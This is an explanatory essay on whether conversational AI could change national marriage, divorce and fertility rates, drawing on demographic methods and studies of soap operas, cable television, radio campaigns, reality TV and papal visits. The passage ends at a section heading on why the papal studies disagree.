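# Can conversational AI change how many people marry, divorce and have children?

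## What it means to shift a life decision across a population

Conversational AI is any computer system that holds a dialogue in ordinary language. People use it to write, study and program, and some ask it whether to leave a partner or have a child. Marriage, divorce and birth rates change with laws, wages and housing prices. Researchers have long suspected that culture affects them too, and have looked for the effects of television dramas, religious leaders and the example of friends. No study has yet shown that conversational AI has changed how many people in any country marry, divorce or have children, so for now the argument that it could has to rely on the effects of earlier influences and on how chatbots affect their users.

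The question matters now because conversational AI has so many users. ChatGPT has more than a billion a week, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, and the Gemini app has more than a billion a month, according to Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026), though many people presumably use both. Only a small part of AI use concerns love or family. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that about 6% of sampled Claude conversations sought personal guidance, and 12% of those were about relationships. But a single AI model that tends to advise most unhappy couples to part could give that advice to millions of people, while a friend with the same view would give it to only a few in a lifetime.

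An *assistant* is a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that people use for many tasks, including personal advice. A *companion chatbot* is one designed or used as a friend or romantic partner, so someone who carries on a romance with ChatGPT is using it as a companion. If a husband asks an assistant whether his marriage is worth saving, the answer may sway him towards staying or leaving. A companion chatbot might instead take up evenings when he would have talked to his wife or, if he were single, met a partner.

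### Changed decisions and changed rates

AI could change one person's decision, change many people's decisions in different directions, or move a national rate. People who worry about AI and family life often confuse these three effects. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 married people ask an assistant whether to leave their spouse, and 1,000 of them would have divorced within the year without asking.

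The weakest claim is that a chatbot's answer changes one user's decision. For example, a woman who would have stayed in her marriage reads the answer and files for divorce. With a billion users, this has very likely happened at least once.

Now suppose 300 people who would have stayed married get divorced after the conversation, while 300 who would have divorced stay married. The assistant has changed the course of 600 marriages, but the number of divorces is still 1,000.

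The advice changes the divorce rate only by the difference between those two groups. If 320 people leave because of the advice and 280 stay because of it, divorces rise by 4%, from 1,000 to 1,040, although the advice has changed the same 600 marriages as before. The 4% applies only to people who asked, so the national rate would rise by less in a country where most couples never ask.

An account of a divorce that followed a chatbot's advice is very weak evidence about the divorce rate. A flat divorce rate, in turn, doesn't show that chatbots have little influence. They could be changing many couples' decisions, perhaps harmfully in some cases, while prompting about as many divorces as they prevent.

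### How demographers count births, marriages and divorces

The *general fertility rate* is the number of births in a year per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44. *Births* (Hamilton, Osterman and Gregory, 2026) reports from provisional data that the rate in the United States fell from 53.8 in 2024 to 53.1 in 2025. The rate is easy to compute but depends on the ages of the women in the population. A country with many women in their early forties will have a lower rate than a country with many women of thirty, even if women of each age are equally likely to give birth in both.

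The *total fertility rate* removes that problem. It is the number of children a woman would have if one year's birth rates applied throughout her life. Hamilton and colleagues give birth rates for eight age groups, from 10–14 to the late forties and beyond. The rates for 2025 add up to 314.8 births per 1,000 women. A woman spends five years in each group, so multiplying the sum by five gives 1,574 births per 1,000 women, or 1.57 each. The same calculation for 2024 gives 1.60. A Wall Street Journal article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima also gives 1.57 for 2025.

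Both measures need a count of women as well as a count of births, and the count of women is an estimate. In April 2025 the US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) published provisional figures showing that the general fertility rate rose by 1% in 2024. Three months later, NCHS's *Final U.S. Birth Data Show a 1% Fertility Rate Decrease* (2025) reported a 1% fall in the rate, although the number of births had still risen by 1%. The agency had recalculated the rate with final birth records and newer population estimates. If someone claims that some influence moved American fertility by 1% in a single year, the claimed effect is no larger than a routine revision.

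For divorce, the choice of denominator matters even more. The crude divorce rate is the number of divorces per 1,000 people, including children and single adults. It falls when fewer people marry, even if marriages last no longer than before. The *refined divorce rate* uses only married people as the denominator. Westrick-Payne (2025), in *Refined Divorce Rate in the U.S.*, put it at 14.2 divorces per 1,000 married women in 2024, down from 14.4 the year before. Her figures come from a large household survey and have a margin of error of plus or minus 0.3. Nearly a million American women divorced in 2024. An influence that ended another 20,000 marriages that year would have raised the rate by about 0.3, which could fall within the survey's margin of error.

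The *refined marriage rate* follows the same principle: it is the number of people who marry in a year per 1,000 who are unmarried.

### Timing effects

A yearly birth rate can change a great deal even when people have the same number of children over their lives. Demographers call this a tempo effect, or *timing effect*. Our World in Data's *Why the total fertility rate doesn't necessarily tell us the number of births…* (2025) describes an imaginary country where the total fertility rate is steady at 2.0. Then a shock leads half the women who had planned a birth in 2023 to wait until 2024, except for those in their last childbearing year, who go ahead. Every woman still has as many children as she would have had without the shock, but the rate drops to 1.1 in 2023, jumps to 2.9 in 2024 and returns to 2.0 in 2025.

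That case is easy to spot because the rebound comes at once, but a slow delay is harder to recognize. Suppose that women have two children each, and that the women born in each year have them about five weeks (roughly a tenth of a year) later in life than the women born the year before. Births that would have taken place over ten years are then spread over eleven, so the total fertility rate falls from 2.0 to about 1.8. It stays there while the delay keeps growing, which may be for decades, and returns to 2.0 when the delay stops growing. An influence that only persuaded each new group of adults to wait slightly longer could therefore look for years as if it were leading people to have fewer children.

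Demographers find out whether births were postponed or never happened by following the women born in one year until they are past childbearing and counting their children. The average number per woman is called completed cohort fertility. Our World in Data's comparison shows that Sweden's total fertility rate has swung up and down since the middle of the twentieth century, while completed fertility stayed close to two children per woman. In Spain, women also had their children later, but they ended up with fewer. A full count to age 55 for women born in 1990 will not be available until 2045, though demographers can make a good estimate once a group's births have levelled off.

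Recent American figures could also reflect either postponed births or the early years of a real decline. Between 2024 and 2025, birth rates fell in every age group under 30 and rose among women in their thirties, according to data from Hamilton and colleagues. Women now in their twenties could be postponing births, or they may never make up the difference. Among women aged 30 to 34, the number of babies was almost exactly the same in both years, and the rate rose because the estimated number of women that age was smaller.

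Marriage and divorce have timing effects too. The demographers Bongaarts and Feeney extended their analysis of births to life-cycle events in general. If people put off their first weddings, fewer weddings take place each year for a while, even if just as many people marry in the end. A steady total can also hide a shift between ages. Manning and Westrick-Payne (2026), in *Refined Marriage Rate Trends by Age Groups, 2010 & 2024*, describe a US marriage rate that has stayed roughly stable since 2010 while younger adults postponed marriage. Similarly, a chatbot might prompt a couple to divorce this year instead of next year, which would raise this year's divorce rate and lower next year's.

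### What would have happened anyway

In 1966, births in Japan dropped suddenly because of a belief that children born in a "fire horse" year bring bad fortune. Many parents had their babies a year earlier or later instead. The next fire-horse year was 2026. Puzzlingly, births to Japanese nationals rose by 0.4% in its first six months, the first rise for that half of the year in 11 years, according to Japan Today's *No. of Japanese newborns rises for 1st time in 11 years* (2026).

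The 0.4% rise in births in 2026 does not show that belief in the fire horse superstition has died out, though it may have. Marriages had risen in 2024 and 2025, and more marriages usually mean more births soon afterwards, so births might have risen by 2% without the superstition. Nobody can observe how many births there would have been in 2026 if it had not been a fire horse year.

This missing number is the *counterfactual*, or what the same people would have done without the influence. Every claim about AI and family life depends on one. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that they cannot determine it from the conversations they analysed: "did Claude change anyone's mind, and who would they have asked instead?" A man who leaves his wife after talking to an assistant may have decided weeks earlier, or he may have been about to ring his sister, who would have given the same advice.

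The cleanest remedy is a randomised trial, in which researchers choose at random who gets the assistant. Random choice makes the two groups alike on average, so the group without the assistant approximates the counterfactual. Such a trial would be hard to run on a nation's marriages, so researchers look for *natural experiments*, in which events outside their control expose some people and not others, almost as a trial would.

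Take two invented towns. In 2024 a phone company gives every household in Eastbrook a free assistant. Westbrook, next door, has a different phone company and gets nothing. The general fertility rates are:

| Town | 2024 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastbrook (assistant) | 60 | 54 | −6 |
| Westbrook (no assistant) | 50 | 47 | −3 |

Estimating the assistant's effect requires birth rates from both towns, before and after it arrived. The assistant can't be blamed for the whole fall of 6 in Eastbrook, because something else was lowering births in both towns. Eastbrook's rate is still 7 higher than the other town's in 2026, but that doesn't show that assistants encourage people to have children, because the gap was 10 before the assistant arrived.

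*Difference-in-differences* avoids both mistakes by comparing the change in the exposed town with the change in the unexposed one. The birth rate fell by 6 in Eastbrook and by 3 in Westbrook, so the estimated effect is −6 − (−3) = −3 births per 1,000 women. The method uses Westbrook's change to estimate that Eastbrook would have gone from 60 to 57 without the assistant. It actually went to 54.

The figure of 57 is right only if both towns would have changed in the same way without the assistant, an assumption called *parallel trends*. Researchers cannot test this directly, but they can look at earlier years. If the rates in 2022 were 63 in Eastbrook and 53 in Westbrook, both towns had been falling by 3 every two years, and the assumption looks reasonable. If Eastbrook's rate was 66 in 2022, it was already falling by 6, and the apparent effect of the assistant was probably just the old trend.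 Even matching earlier trends prove little if a factory closed in Eastbrook in 2025. The estimate also depends on whether the towns would have changed by the same number or the same percentage. Westbrook's fall of 3 was a fall of 6%. If Eastbrook would have fallen by the same percentage, its counterfactual is 56.4 and the effect shrinks to −2.4.

The comparison also depends on why the company chose Eastbrook for the assistant. If its cables already ran there, the choice was unrelated to births, but if it wanted to reach young professionals, who were already putting off children, their delay could be mistaken for an effect of the assistant. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) addressed the same problem using a Brazilian television network that reached different areas in different years, and found that fertility had not begun to fall before the signal arrived.

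Even a sound comparison of this kind does not solve the timing problem. Eastbrook's missing births may happen later, in 2028, and only a longer study would count them.

### Five ways an influence could spread

Research on older influences suggests five channels through which conversational AI might act. Stories can show people ways to live that they rarely see around them, such as having a small family or being content after divorce. A trusted voice, such as a religious leader, can make a choice seem right to followers who had hesitated over it. People may become more likely to marry, separate or have babies when they see their peers do so. An evening with a phone or a companion chatbot displaces time that could be spent finding a partner or getting on with one. Personal advice can address someone's own marriage or doubts about having a child, which a television drama cannot do.

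## Television dramas and reality shows

Brazil's total fertility rate fell from 6.3 children per woman in 1960 to 2.9 in 1991 and 2.3 in 2000. No government policy caused this decline. The military rulers of the time were more interested in settling remote border regions, and for some years even advertising contraceptives was illegal. The share of households with a television rose from 8% in 1970 to 81% in 1991. Most Brazilians watched the same evening soap operas, or *novelas*, on a network called Rede Globo.

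La Ferrara and colleagues coded 115 novelas that Globo aired in its two most popular evening slots between 1965 and 1999. Among leading female characters under 50, 72% had no children and 21% had one. The novelas did not explicitly deal with family planning. The families were small partly for the writers' convenience, because a typical plot follows four or five families and the cast would become unmanageable if each had six children.

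Viewers still noticed the pattern. In a focus group from the early 1990s, middle- and lower-class women used photographs and drawings to portray television families and ordinary families. They showed the television families as small, rich and happy, and the ordinary ones with more children, less money and unhappy faces.

If viewers came to want smaller families, births should have fallen more where people could watch Globo than where they could not. La Ferrara and colleagues tested this with census data from 1970 to 1991.

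### How the signal spread

Globo began broadcasting in 1965 and took decades to cover the country. Its signal reached 4 of Brazil's 3,659 census areas (roughly municipalities) in 1970, 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. This slow spread allowed a difference-in-differences comparison across thousands of places instead of two. Researchers could compare a town that got the signal in 1978 with one that still had no signal in 1980.

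A simpler comparison would have overstated Globo's effect about tenfold. After allowing for the national decline in fertility, women in areas with the signal had 0.30 fewer children on average than women in areas without it. But Globo had reached the most developed parts of Brazil first, and women there already had smaller families. When the researchers compared each area with its own past and allowed for changes in wealth, schooling, marriage and medical staff, the difference shrank to 0.03.

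The remaining link could still be misleading if Globo tended to arrive just as births in a town were about to fall. The history of the licences makes this less likely. According to La Ferrara and colleagues, the military government chose Globo as its partner in uniting the country and handed out broadcasting licences as political favours. The elected governments that followed similarly gave licences to companies linked to congressmen shortly before important votes. These political motives have no obvious connection with how many children people in a town were planning to have.

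An area's earlier change in fertility did not predict when Globo would arrive. Areas that would get the signal only by the next census had no fewer births than expected, and a signal in the neighbouring area made no difference. These results are hard to explain if Globo simply followed modernisation as it spread from town to town.

### How much births fell, and among whom

The average of 0.03 fewer children per woman is small partly because it includes children born long before the signal came. The researchers therefore also estimated the chance that a woman would give birth in a given year. The census did not directly ask women when they had given birth, so the researchers worked it out from the ages of the children at home. If a woman in 1991 lived with a two-year-old and a seven-year-old, she had given birth in 1989 and 1984. A 5% sample of the 1991 census gave them about 2.1 million observations,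 each of one woman in one year.

DellaVigna and La Ferrara (2015), in *Economic and Social Impacts of the Media*, report that in the published version of the study, living in an area with Globo lowered a woman's yearly chance of giving birth by 0.5 percentage points, or 5%. Among 1,000 women aged 15 to 49, that means about 89 births in a year instead of 94. An extra 1.6 years of schooling for women was associated with a similar fall. Globo's expansion accounted for about 7% of the fall in the chance of a birth between 1980 and 1991.

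The effect was strongest among women with little education. In the 2008 draft, the estimated fall was 1.4 points for a woman with no schooling, compared with an average of 0.55 points. It shrank by about 0.2 points with each year of school and would have reached zero at seven or eight years. La Ferrara and colleagues suggest that better-off women already knew about other ways of living from books and from friends with small families, so they had less to learn from television.

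Age mattered too:

| Woman's age | Yearly chance of a birth | Estimated effect of Globo |
|---|---|---|
| 15–24 | 9.9% | −0.2 points (not statistically significant) |
| 25–34 | 13.5% | −0.9 points |
| 35–44 | 5.7% | −0.7 points |

Young women kept having their first children at the usual age. In both 1970 and 1991, the average Brazilian woman had about one child by age 24. The change came later, when mothers of three or four decided whether to have another. If a woman experienced the reductions in the table every year from age 25 to 44, she would have about 0.17 fewer children in all, which is about one fewer child for every six women.

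This pattern also makes the Brazilian result more likely to be a real reduction in family size than a postponement of births. A 22-year-old who puts off her first baby can have it at 27, but a woman who decides at 38 that she has enough children rarely has another later.

### Was it the novelas?

Globo also broadcast news and advertisements, and watching any programme takes up time in the evening. Births might therefore have fallen after the signal arrived for reasons unrelated to the small families of the heroines in its dramas.

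DellaVigna and La Ferrara describe the difficulty with a simple model. Let *b* be the effect on births of time spent watching novelas, *b̄* the average effect of everything people do with their time, and *s* the share of time spent on novelas. When novelas become easier to receive, births change in proportion to *s*(*b* − *b̄*). Births could fall even if novelas had no effect of their own (*b* = 0), provided that watching replaced activities that tend to lead to births. When only the plot changes and people watch as much as before, no other activity is replaced, so births change by *s* times the change in *b*. Differences between plots are therefore better evidence of content's effect than the arrival of the signal is.

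La Ferrara and colleagues first checked whether viewers cared enough about the characters to copy something from them. They compared the 20 most common names among Brazilian fifth-graders in each area in 2004, most of whom were born in 1994, with the names of the main characters in the 1994 novelas. At least one name matched in 33% of the areas with the signal (105 of 319), but in only 8.5% of those without it (4 of 47). Novela names tend to be unusual, so the matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. However, this shows little more than that people paid attention to the characters, since naming a baby after a heroine is much easier than deciding not to have one.

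Globo's effect on births was about twice as large after years in which a heroine moved up in society (0.6 percentage points) as after other years (0.3). Such plots came and went several times, so a steady trend towards smaller families cannot easily explain the difference. The effect was also larger for women within four years of a heroine's age, at about 0.75 points, compared with 0.45 for other women. This second comparison is less secure because Globo's effect was stronger among women over 25 anyway. If most heroines were in their late twenties or thirties, some of the apparent identification with them could be an effect of age.

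A rival network provided another test. SBT, the second most popular network, started in 1980 and relied on imported programmes, including Mexican and American soap operas, which Brazilians generally did not see as realistic pictures of their own society. Its arrival had no statistically significant effect on births. This is only weak evidence that the Brazilian stories mattered, because SBT reached too few areas in those years to give a precise estimate. The best estimate was a fall of 0.23 points in the yearly chance of a birth, with a margin of error of about 0.33, so an effect as large as Globo's 0.55 points is just within the range.

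La Ferrara and colleagues call the evidence on content "only suggestive", which seems right. The plot comparisons are the best part of that evidence. According to The Communication Initiative, Globo answered that its dramas reflected the trends of the time rather than causing them. The writers probably did follow social change, but this doesn't explain the main result. If the novelas had only mirrored a change happening everywhere, births would have fallen just as much in towns that could not yet watch them.

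### A small rise in separation and divorce

Only 29% of the leading female characters in Globo's novelas were married, 12% were divorced or separated, and 26% were unfaithful to their partners. In *Television and Divorce*, Chong and La Ferrara (2009) used the same three censuses and the same spread of the signal, and found that the share of women who were separated or divorced rose after Globo arrived. The rise was larger in small areas, where the signal reached more of the population.

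The Inter-American Development Bank's *Brazilian soap operas shown to impact social behaviors* reports that the share of women aged 15 to 49 who were divorced or separated rose by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, or 10 to 20 women in every 10,000. Chong, who worked at the bank, called the increase small but statistically significant, and the bank compares it to the effect of an extra six months of schooling. The share rose by 0.1 percentage points on average when a novela's heroine was divorced or unmarried.

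These figures measure the share of women who were divorced or separated on census day, not the number of divorces in a year. That share would rise if divorced or separated women took longer to remarry, even if no more marriages ended. The bank also acknowledges that the supporting data were more limited than in the fertility study. The divorce result points in the same direction as the one on births, but on its own it would be weak evidence that dramas end marriages.

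### Cable television in India

A census records births and marriages but not attitudes, so the Brazilian data cannot show whether viewers' attitudes changed first. *The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2009) used surveys that covered attitudes as well. The surveys followed 180 villages in five Indian states from 2001 to 2003, and 21 of the villages got cable television in that time. After cable arrived, women named fewer situations in which they found it acceptable for a husband to beat his wife, expressed a weaker preference for sons and had more say in household decisions. They were also less likely to be pregnant. Some of the changes were as large as the difference between women whose education differed by five years.

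The villages had followed similar trends before cable arrived, and those that got it later did not show the changes before then. But the study is much smaller than the Brazilian one, and births fell mainly because the gaps between them grew longer. Women may have had the same number of children, only later, and three years of surveys are too few to tell.

Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2019), in *All you need is cable TV?*, reanalysed the data and reproduced most of the results. They worried, however, that the sample was too small to support these results reliably, and some effects weakened when they constructed the measures differently. They also found that cable had no effect on women without any education, the group that responded most in Brazil. Births fell after television arrived in both countries, but this difference makes it hard to predict which users a new medium will influence.

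### A deliberate message on the radio

In Brazil and India, falling births were an unintended effect of entertainment. A trial in Burkina Faso tested a deliberate message. It used random assignment, so the researchers did not need to assume parallel trends.

In *Mass Media and Contraception Use*, Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen (2026) tested a central claim of modernisation theory, that fertility declines when mass media arrive. They randomly chose 8 of 16 local radio stations to carry an intensive family planning campaign for two and a half years. They also gave radios to 1,600 randomly chosen women who had no access to mass media, half of them in campaign areas and half in areas where the stations kept their usual programmes. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Mass Media and Family Planning Campaigns on Contraception Use*, the stations reached 5.1 million people, and the researchers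 surveyed 7,515 women in 252 villages.

In areas with ordinary programmes, getting a radio lowered contraceptive use by 14% and reinforced traditional ideas about men and women. In campaign areas, getting a radio raised contraceptive use by 16%. The campaign also reduced births by 9%.

So the same device had opposite effects on women, depending on what the station played. This seriously weakens any general claim that media make people want fewer children. Globo's novelas and Burkina Faso's ordinary radio both brought mass media to poor women for the first time, but births fell with the novelas, while contraceptive use fell with the radio.

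The campaign also seems to have worked differently from the novelas. Glennerster and colleagues attribute the result to women believing less misinformation, rather than to changes in their attitudes or preferences. If a woman wants to wait before having another child but has been frightened by a false claim about contraception, correct information can change her behaviour without a role model or any change in her views about family.

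The trial randomized the campaign by station, with only 16 stations in total. Many women use contraception to space their children, so some of the missing births may only be delayed. Still, of the three studies, this one gives the strongest evidence that a broadcast can change birth rates, because it assigned the campaign at random.

An audience's existing beliefs can matter as much as the message. In an example from DellaVigna and La Ferrara, Italian television made Albanians more likely to emigrate, while the spread of private television in Indonesia made people less likely to move within the country. One possible explanation is that Indonesians had been too hopeful about life elsewhere, and television made their expectations more realistic.

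### *16 and Pregnant*

The American reality show *16 and Pregnant* similarly seemed to teach viewers that teenage motherhood was harder than they had thought. The show, which began on MTV in June 2009, follows teenagers through the last months of pregnancy and the first months of motherhood. *Teen Mom* and *Teen Mom 2* continued the theme. Kearney and Levine (2014), in *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, concluded that the shows had prevented a large number of births.

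Comparing how fast teenage births fell in places where more or fewer young people watched a show about teenage pregnancy could mislead, because girls in places where many teenagers get pregnant may be more interested in the show. Differences in viewing could then result from local birth patterns rather than cause them.

Kearney and Levine tried to avoid this problem with an *instrumental variable*, a third factor that predicts exposure but should not affect the outcome in any other way. They used the ratings of all MTV programmes in the year before the show began. They assumed that where more people already watched MTV out of habit, more would watch *16 and Pregnant*, whatever local teenagers thought about pregnancy. The data covered 205 local television markets from 2005 to 2010.

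In markets where MTV's earlier rating was one point higher, the rating of *16 and Pregnant* was later about 1.5 points higher. If teenage births in those markets also fell by 3% more after the show began, to use an invented figure, the fall would be 3 divided by 1.5, or 2%, for each rating point of the show. Multiplying that by the show's average rating gives an estimate for the whole country.

The estimated effect changed between versions of the paper. DellaVigna and La Ferrara cite the early figure, a 5.7% fall in teenage births over the show's first 18 months, which was about a third of the total decline in that period. In the final version, Kearney and Levine put the fall at 4.3%, or 24% of the decline. As supporting evidence, they found that more people searched Google for and tweeted about birth control and abortion on days with a new episode, which at least suggests that viewers thought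 about the subject.

Even the smaller figure would be extraordinary for a television show. In 2010 the US government funded 102 projects to prevent teenage pregnancy. Most had randomised evaluations, and few of the projects turned out to change teenagers' behaviour.

### An effect before there was a show

Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2016), in *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?*, reproduced Kearney and Levine's numbers and then applied the method to years in which the show did not exist. They pretended it had started in summer 2003, then autumn 2003, and so on up to early 2008. Each time they used 18 quarters of data before the imaginary launch and 6 from the launch onwards, as in the original study. If the method were sound, these *placebo tests* should mostly have found no effect.

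In 10 of the 19 tests, births fell significantly more in markets with many MTV viewers. All but one of the 19 estimates showed a fall, and most were roughly as large as the original result. With an imaginary launch in the summer of 2006, three years before the real one, each rating point of the show appeared to lower teenage births by almost 2%. The tests overlap in time, so they are not independent, but chance alone would be expected to produce only one or two significant results.

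Something else must have been lowering births faster where people watched a lot of MTV. Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2018), in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions*, point to the ethnic make-up of the markets. Black women and girls made up 7.6% of the female population in the quarter of markets with the least MTV viewing and 20.3% in the quarter with the most. The Hispanic share was also lowest where people watched the least MTV. Between 2005 and 2010, teenage births fell by an average of 1.9% a year among white teenagers, 2.9% among Black teenagers and 6.3% among Hispanic teenagers. The recession that began shortly before the show may have widened these differences. Teenage births would therefore have fallen at different rates in markets with different populations even if MTV had never made the show.

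When Jaeger and colleagues let the trend in births vary with each market's ethnic make-up and unemployment, the estimated effect of the show shrank to about a tenth of its original size and was no longer statistically significant. Adjusting for ethnic make-up alone cut it to about a third, which was also not significant, while adjusting for unemployment alone changed little. They also noted that Kearney and Levine had found no effect among Black or Hispanic teenagers when analysing each group separately, even though those teenagers watched the show at least as much as white teenagers did. The evidence from Google and Twitter also depended on which periods the analysis included and how it weighted them.

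Kearney and Levine stood by their findings. They replied that their critics had confirmed every number in the paper, that trends had been parallel in the years they used, and that a spurious effect in an earlier period does not rule out a genuine break when the show began. The last point is logically correct, but the method gave false alarms about half the time, so there is little reason to trust its result for 2009. The adjustments for ethnic make-up also answer their point about parallel trends in the years used, because Jaeger and colleagues made them within the original period of 2005 to 2010.

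In a third paper, *The Promise and Pitfalls of Differences-in-Differences* (2018), Ariella Kahn-Lang and Kevin Lang used the dispute to examine what a difference-in-differences study should have to justify. They argue that researchers should first explain why the two groups started at different levels, and why the same cause would not also make them change at different speeds. If teenage births were higher in some markets because of poverty, for example, a recession could easily hit those markets harder. They also ask researchers to justify measuring change in percentages rather than in numbers of births, a choice that can alter the estimate.

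Whether the groups' trends matched or diverged in earlier years, this does not prove that the same pattern would have continued. A test that finds no significant difference in earlier trends may also have too little data to detect one.

The 4.3% figure is not a reliable guide to what media can do. *16 and Pregnant* may still have prevented some births, because the adjustments that made the estimated effect disappear also remove much of the variation between markets and could hide a modest effect. The available data can't separate such an effect from the changes that were already under way.

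### Why a simultaneous release is hard to study

The difference between the Brazilian study and the American one comes mostly from how the programmes reached viewers, not from the researchers' skill. Kearney and Levine also studied the children's programme *Sesame Street*, and had much better data for it because access varied from place to place. When it began in 1969, about a third of Americans could not receive it, partly because many stations showing it broadcast on UHF, which many television sets could not pick up. Whether a family could watch depended largely on its distance from a transmitter and the kind of signal the transmitter sent. By 2009 a cable channel could release a show to the whole country on one evening.

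That leaves no unexposed group to compare with. Comparing births before and after June 2009 can't isolate the show's effect, because the teenage birth rate had been falling for most of the time since 1991, from 61.1 births per 1,000 to 24.2 by 2014, and the recession came at almost the same time as the show. Other countries are poor comparisons because their schools, welfare systems and attitudes to sex are different. Trudeau compared younger teenagers with women of 19 and over, who could also watch the show, and Jaeger and colleagues note that she found no effect on birth rates.

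The remaining option is to compare places where more people watched with places where fewer did, as Kearney and Levine tried to do, but people choose what to watch. A Brazilian woman in 1979 could not decide whether her town had a Globo transmitter, so its presence had little to do with her wishes. Whether an American teenager chooses to watch MTV is related to her age, income, neighbourhood and friends, all of which also affect whether she has a baby. Using viewing habits from the year before does not remove this problem, because people chose what to watch then too.

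A new conversational AI model usually becomes available to a whole country on the same day, and anyone with a phone can try it. Researchers can find out which cities use it most, but people there chose to use it, just as American teenagers chose to watch MTV. Still, a product sold nationwide sometimes reaches people unevenly. For its first few years in the United States, the iPhone officially worked only on AT&T's network, so people in places with poor AT&T coverage had less reason to buy one.

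## Religious leaders and celebrities

Researchers can compare outcomes before and after a papal visit, and often compare the places a pope visited with places he didn't. This is possible because he can visit only a few cities at a time, on dates known months ahead, whereas a new AI model can reach a whole country in a day. Papal visits also influence people differently from the novelas. A Brazilian viewer might have learned from a soap opera that a woman with one child could be happy, but a Catholic who heard John Paul II condemn contraception already knew the Church condemned it.

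Bassi and Rasul (2017), in *Persuasion*, call messages that tell people nothing new "non-informative communication". Such messages can still change behaviour, because people don't always do what they believe they should. A respected leader's approval or disapproval can make a choice feel honourable or shameful. He can also draw attention to a teaching that people had stopped thinking about. Farina and Pathania (2019), in *Papal visits and abortions*, counted 57 articles about the pope in Bari's local newspaper in the week he visited the city, compared with two each in a national paper and a paper from another province. Some people also feel a personal bond with a leader they have never met, and may want to please him as they would a relative.

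### A pope in Brazil

John Paul II spent ten days in Brazil in October 1991. Interviewers for a large household survey happened to be asking women about contraception and childbearing from September to December, so Bassi and Rasul could compare answers from before, during and after the visit.

Family was a major theme of the trip. According to the American Economic Association's *The power of Papal persuasion* (2017), the pope used the words "marriage" and "children" more than twice as often as on his 1980 visit. He also spoke of abortion, contraceptives and sterilization, which he had not mentioned in 1980.

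After the visit, the share of women who intended to use contraception fell by more than 40%, and unprotected sex became 30% more frequent. Births rose nine months later, but that birth cohort was only 1.6% larger as a result. Some women may have told the interviewer what they thought a good Catholic should say. A study that asks people about their plans just after they talk to an assistant could exaggerate the assistant's influence in the same way.

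Even the 1.6% effect came from women changing when they had children. Bassi and Rasul looked at surveys from 1996 and 2006 and found no lasting change in how many children women had.

### Fewer abortions in Italy

Popes made 129 official visits to Italian provinces between 1979 and 2012. Farina and Pathania used official monthly counts of abortions and births to compare changes in the provinces a pope visited with changes elsewhere. Abortions barely changed in the first two months after a visit. They were about 10 to 20% lower from the third month to the fourteenth, and then the difference disappeared. The size of the fall is uncertain, since the largest quarterly estimate, 17%, has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

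Fewer abortions should mean more babies, unless fewer women get pregnant. About 20 in every 100 pregnancies ended in abortion at the time. If 15% of those women had given birth instead, births would have risen by about 3.7%, or 3 extra babies for every 80 births. Farina and Pathania found no significant change in births, and their margin of error rules out a rise of more than about 1.2%.

They conclude that women became more careful to avoid unwanted pregnancies, and they explain their reasoning with a small model. A woman who does not want a child chooses a level of precaution *c*, which can include abstaining from sex. Precaution imposes a burden *f*(*c*) on her and lowers her chance of conceiving, *p*(*c*). If she conceives, she chooses either an abortion, with burden *a*, or a birth, with burden *b*, whichever burden is smaller. She therefore picks *c* to minimize *f*(*c*) + *p*(*c*)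 × min(*a*, *b*).

A papal visit can make abortion feel worse. This makes no difference to a woman who would have had the baby anyway. For a woman who would still choose abortion, an unwanted pregnancy is now worse, so she takes more care to avoid pregnancy and is less likely to need an abortion. Births rise only if the visit makes abortion seem worse than having the baby to some women who would otherwise have ended their pregnancies. Since births stayed flat, there were probably few of these women.

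The delay also fits this account. Women usually discover a pregnancy six to eight weeks after conception and need another few weeks to arrange an abortion, so if couples took more care to avoid pregnancy from the day of the visit, abortions would fall two or three months later. If women had instead turned to secret, unrecorded abortions, births would also have stayed flat, but recorded abortions should have dropped at once.

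Nobody knows which precautions couples took. Pathania calls less frequent sex the most logical explanation in the University of Sussex's *Italians take vow of chastity when the Pope is in town*, but he couldn't find an Italian survey to test this. Some women may have used more contraception, which the Church also opposes.

### Sixteen visits to Latin America

A larger study, *Religion and Demography* (Iyer, Lopez de mesa Moyano and Moorthy, 2024), examines 16 visits by John Paul II to 13 Latin American countries between 1979 and 1996. The researchers counted back nine months from births recorded in surveys of women to test whether conceptions became more common after the pope came. In the month of the visit, the chance of conceiving fell by 0.23 percentage points on average, perhaps because people were travelling or going to services. In the years that followed, it was significantly higher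 after 15 of the 16 visits, with an average rise of 0.43 points. That would be an increase of more than a quarter over the usual chance of about 1.5% a month.

This figure is probably much too high. Iyer and colleagues estimated it separately for each country and counted every woman there as exposed once the pope had arrived, so they had no comparison group. They allowed for a steady trend in births, but the estimate would still include any extra births caused by, for example, an economic recovery in those years. When they pooled the countries and removed whatever was common to all of them in a given year, the long-term rise for women in the regions he visited was only 0.06 points, or about 4%. That rise was significantly larger than the change for women elsewhere, which is better evidence that the visits mattered.

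The Kellogg Institute, where Iyer is a fellow, reports that the visits led to between 220,000 and 251,000 extra births within two to five years. That total fits the smaller estimate better. Brazil alone had more than three million births a year, so a 25% rise there would have produced that many extra births within a few months.

Iyer and colleagues also report that the increase came mostly from first births. This is hard to interpret, because the birth rate of women who were childless when the pope arrived started at zero and could not fall.

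The content of the speeches seemed to matter. Each extra mention of marriage per speech was associated with a 0.72-point rise in the monthly chance of conceiving and with more first marriages. Mentions of premarital sex were associated with more marriages but fewer conceptions. However, the comparison covers only 16 visits, and bishops and governments often invite a pope to speak about a country's particular problems, so differences between the speeches may reflect differences between the countries.

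Households with a car responded more to the pope than those without (0.21 points compared with 0.06), and educated women responded more than uneducated ones. Globo's novelas had the most effect on women with little schooling, who had the most to learn from them. Educated women may similarly have had more to change in response to the pope, because they were more likely to be using contraception and so could stop.

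More puzzlingly, conceptions also rose among people who were not Catholic. Iyer and colleagues suggest that practising Catholics had less to change because they were already following the pope's teaching. But the rise among non-Catholics could also mean that something other than the pope was raising births.

### Why the papal studies disagree

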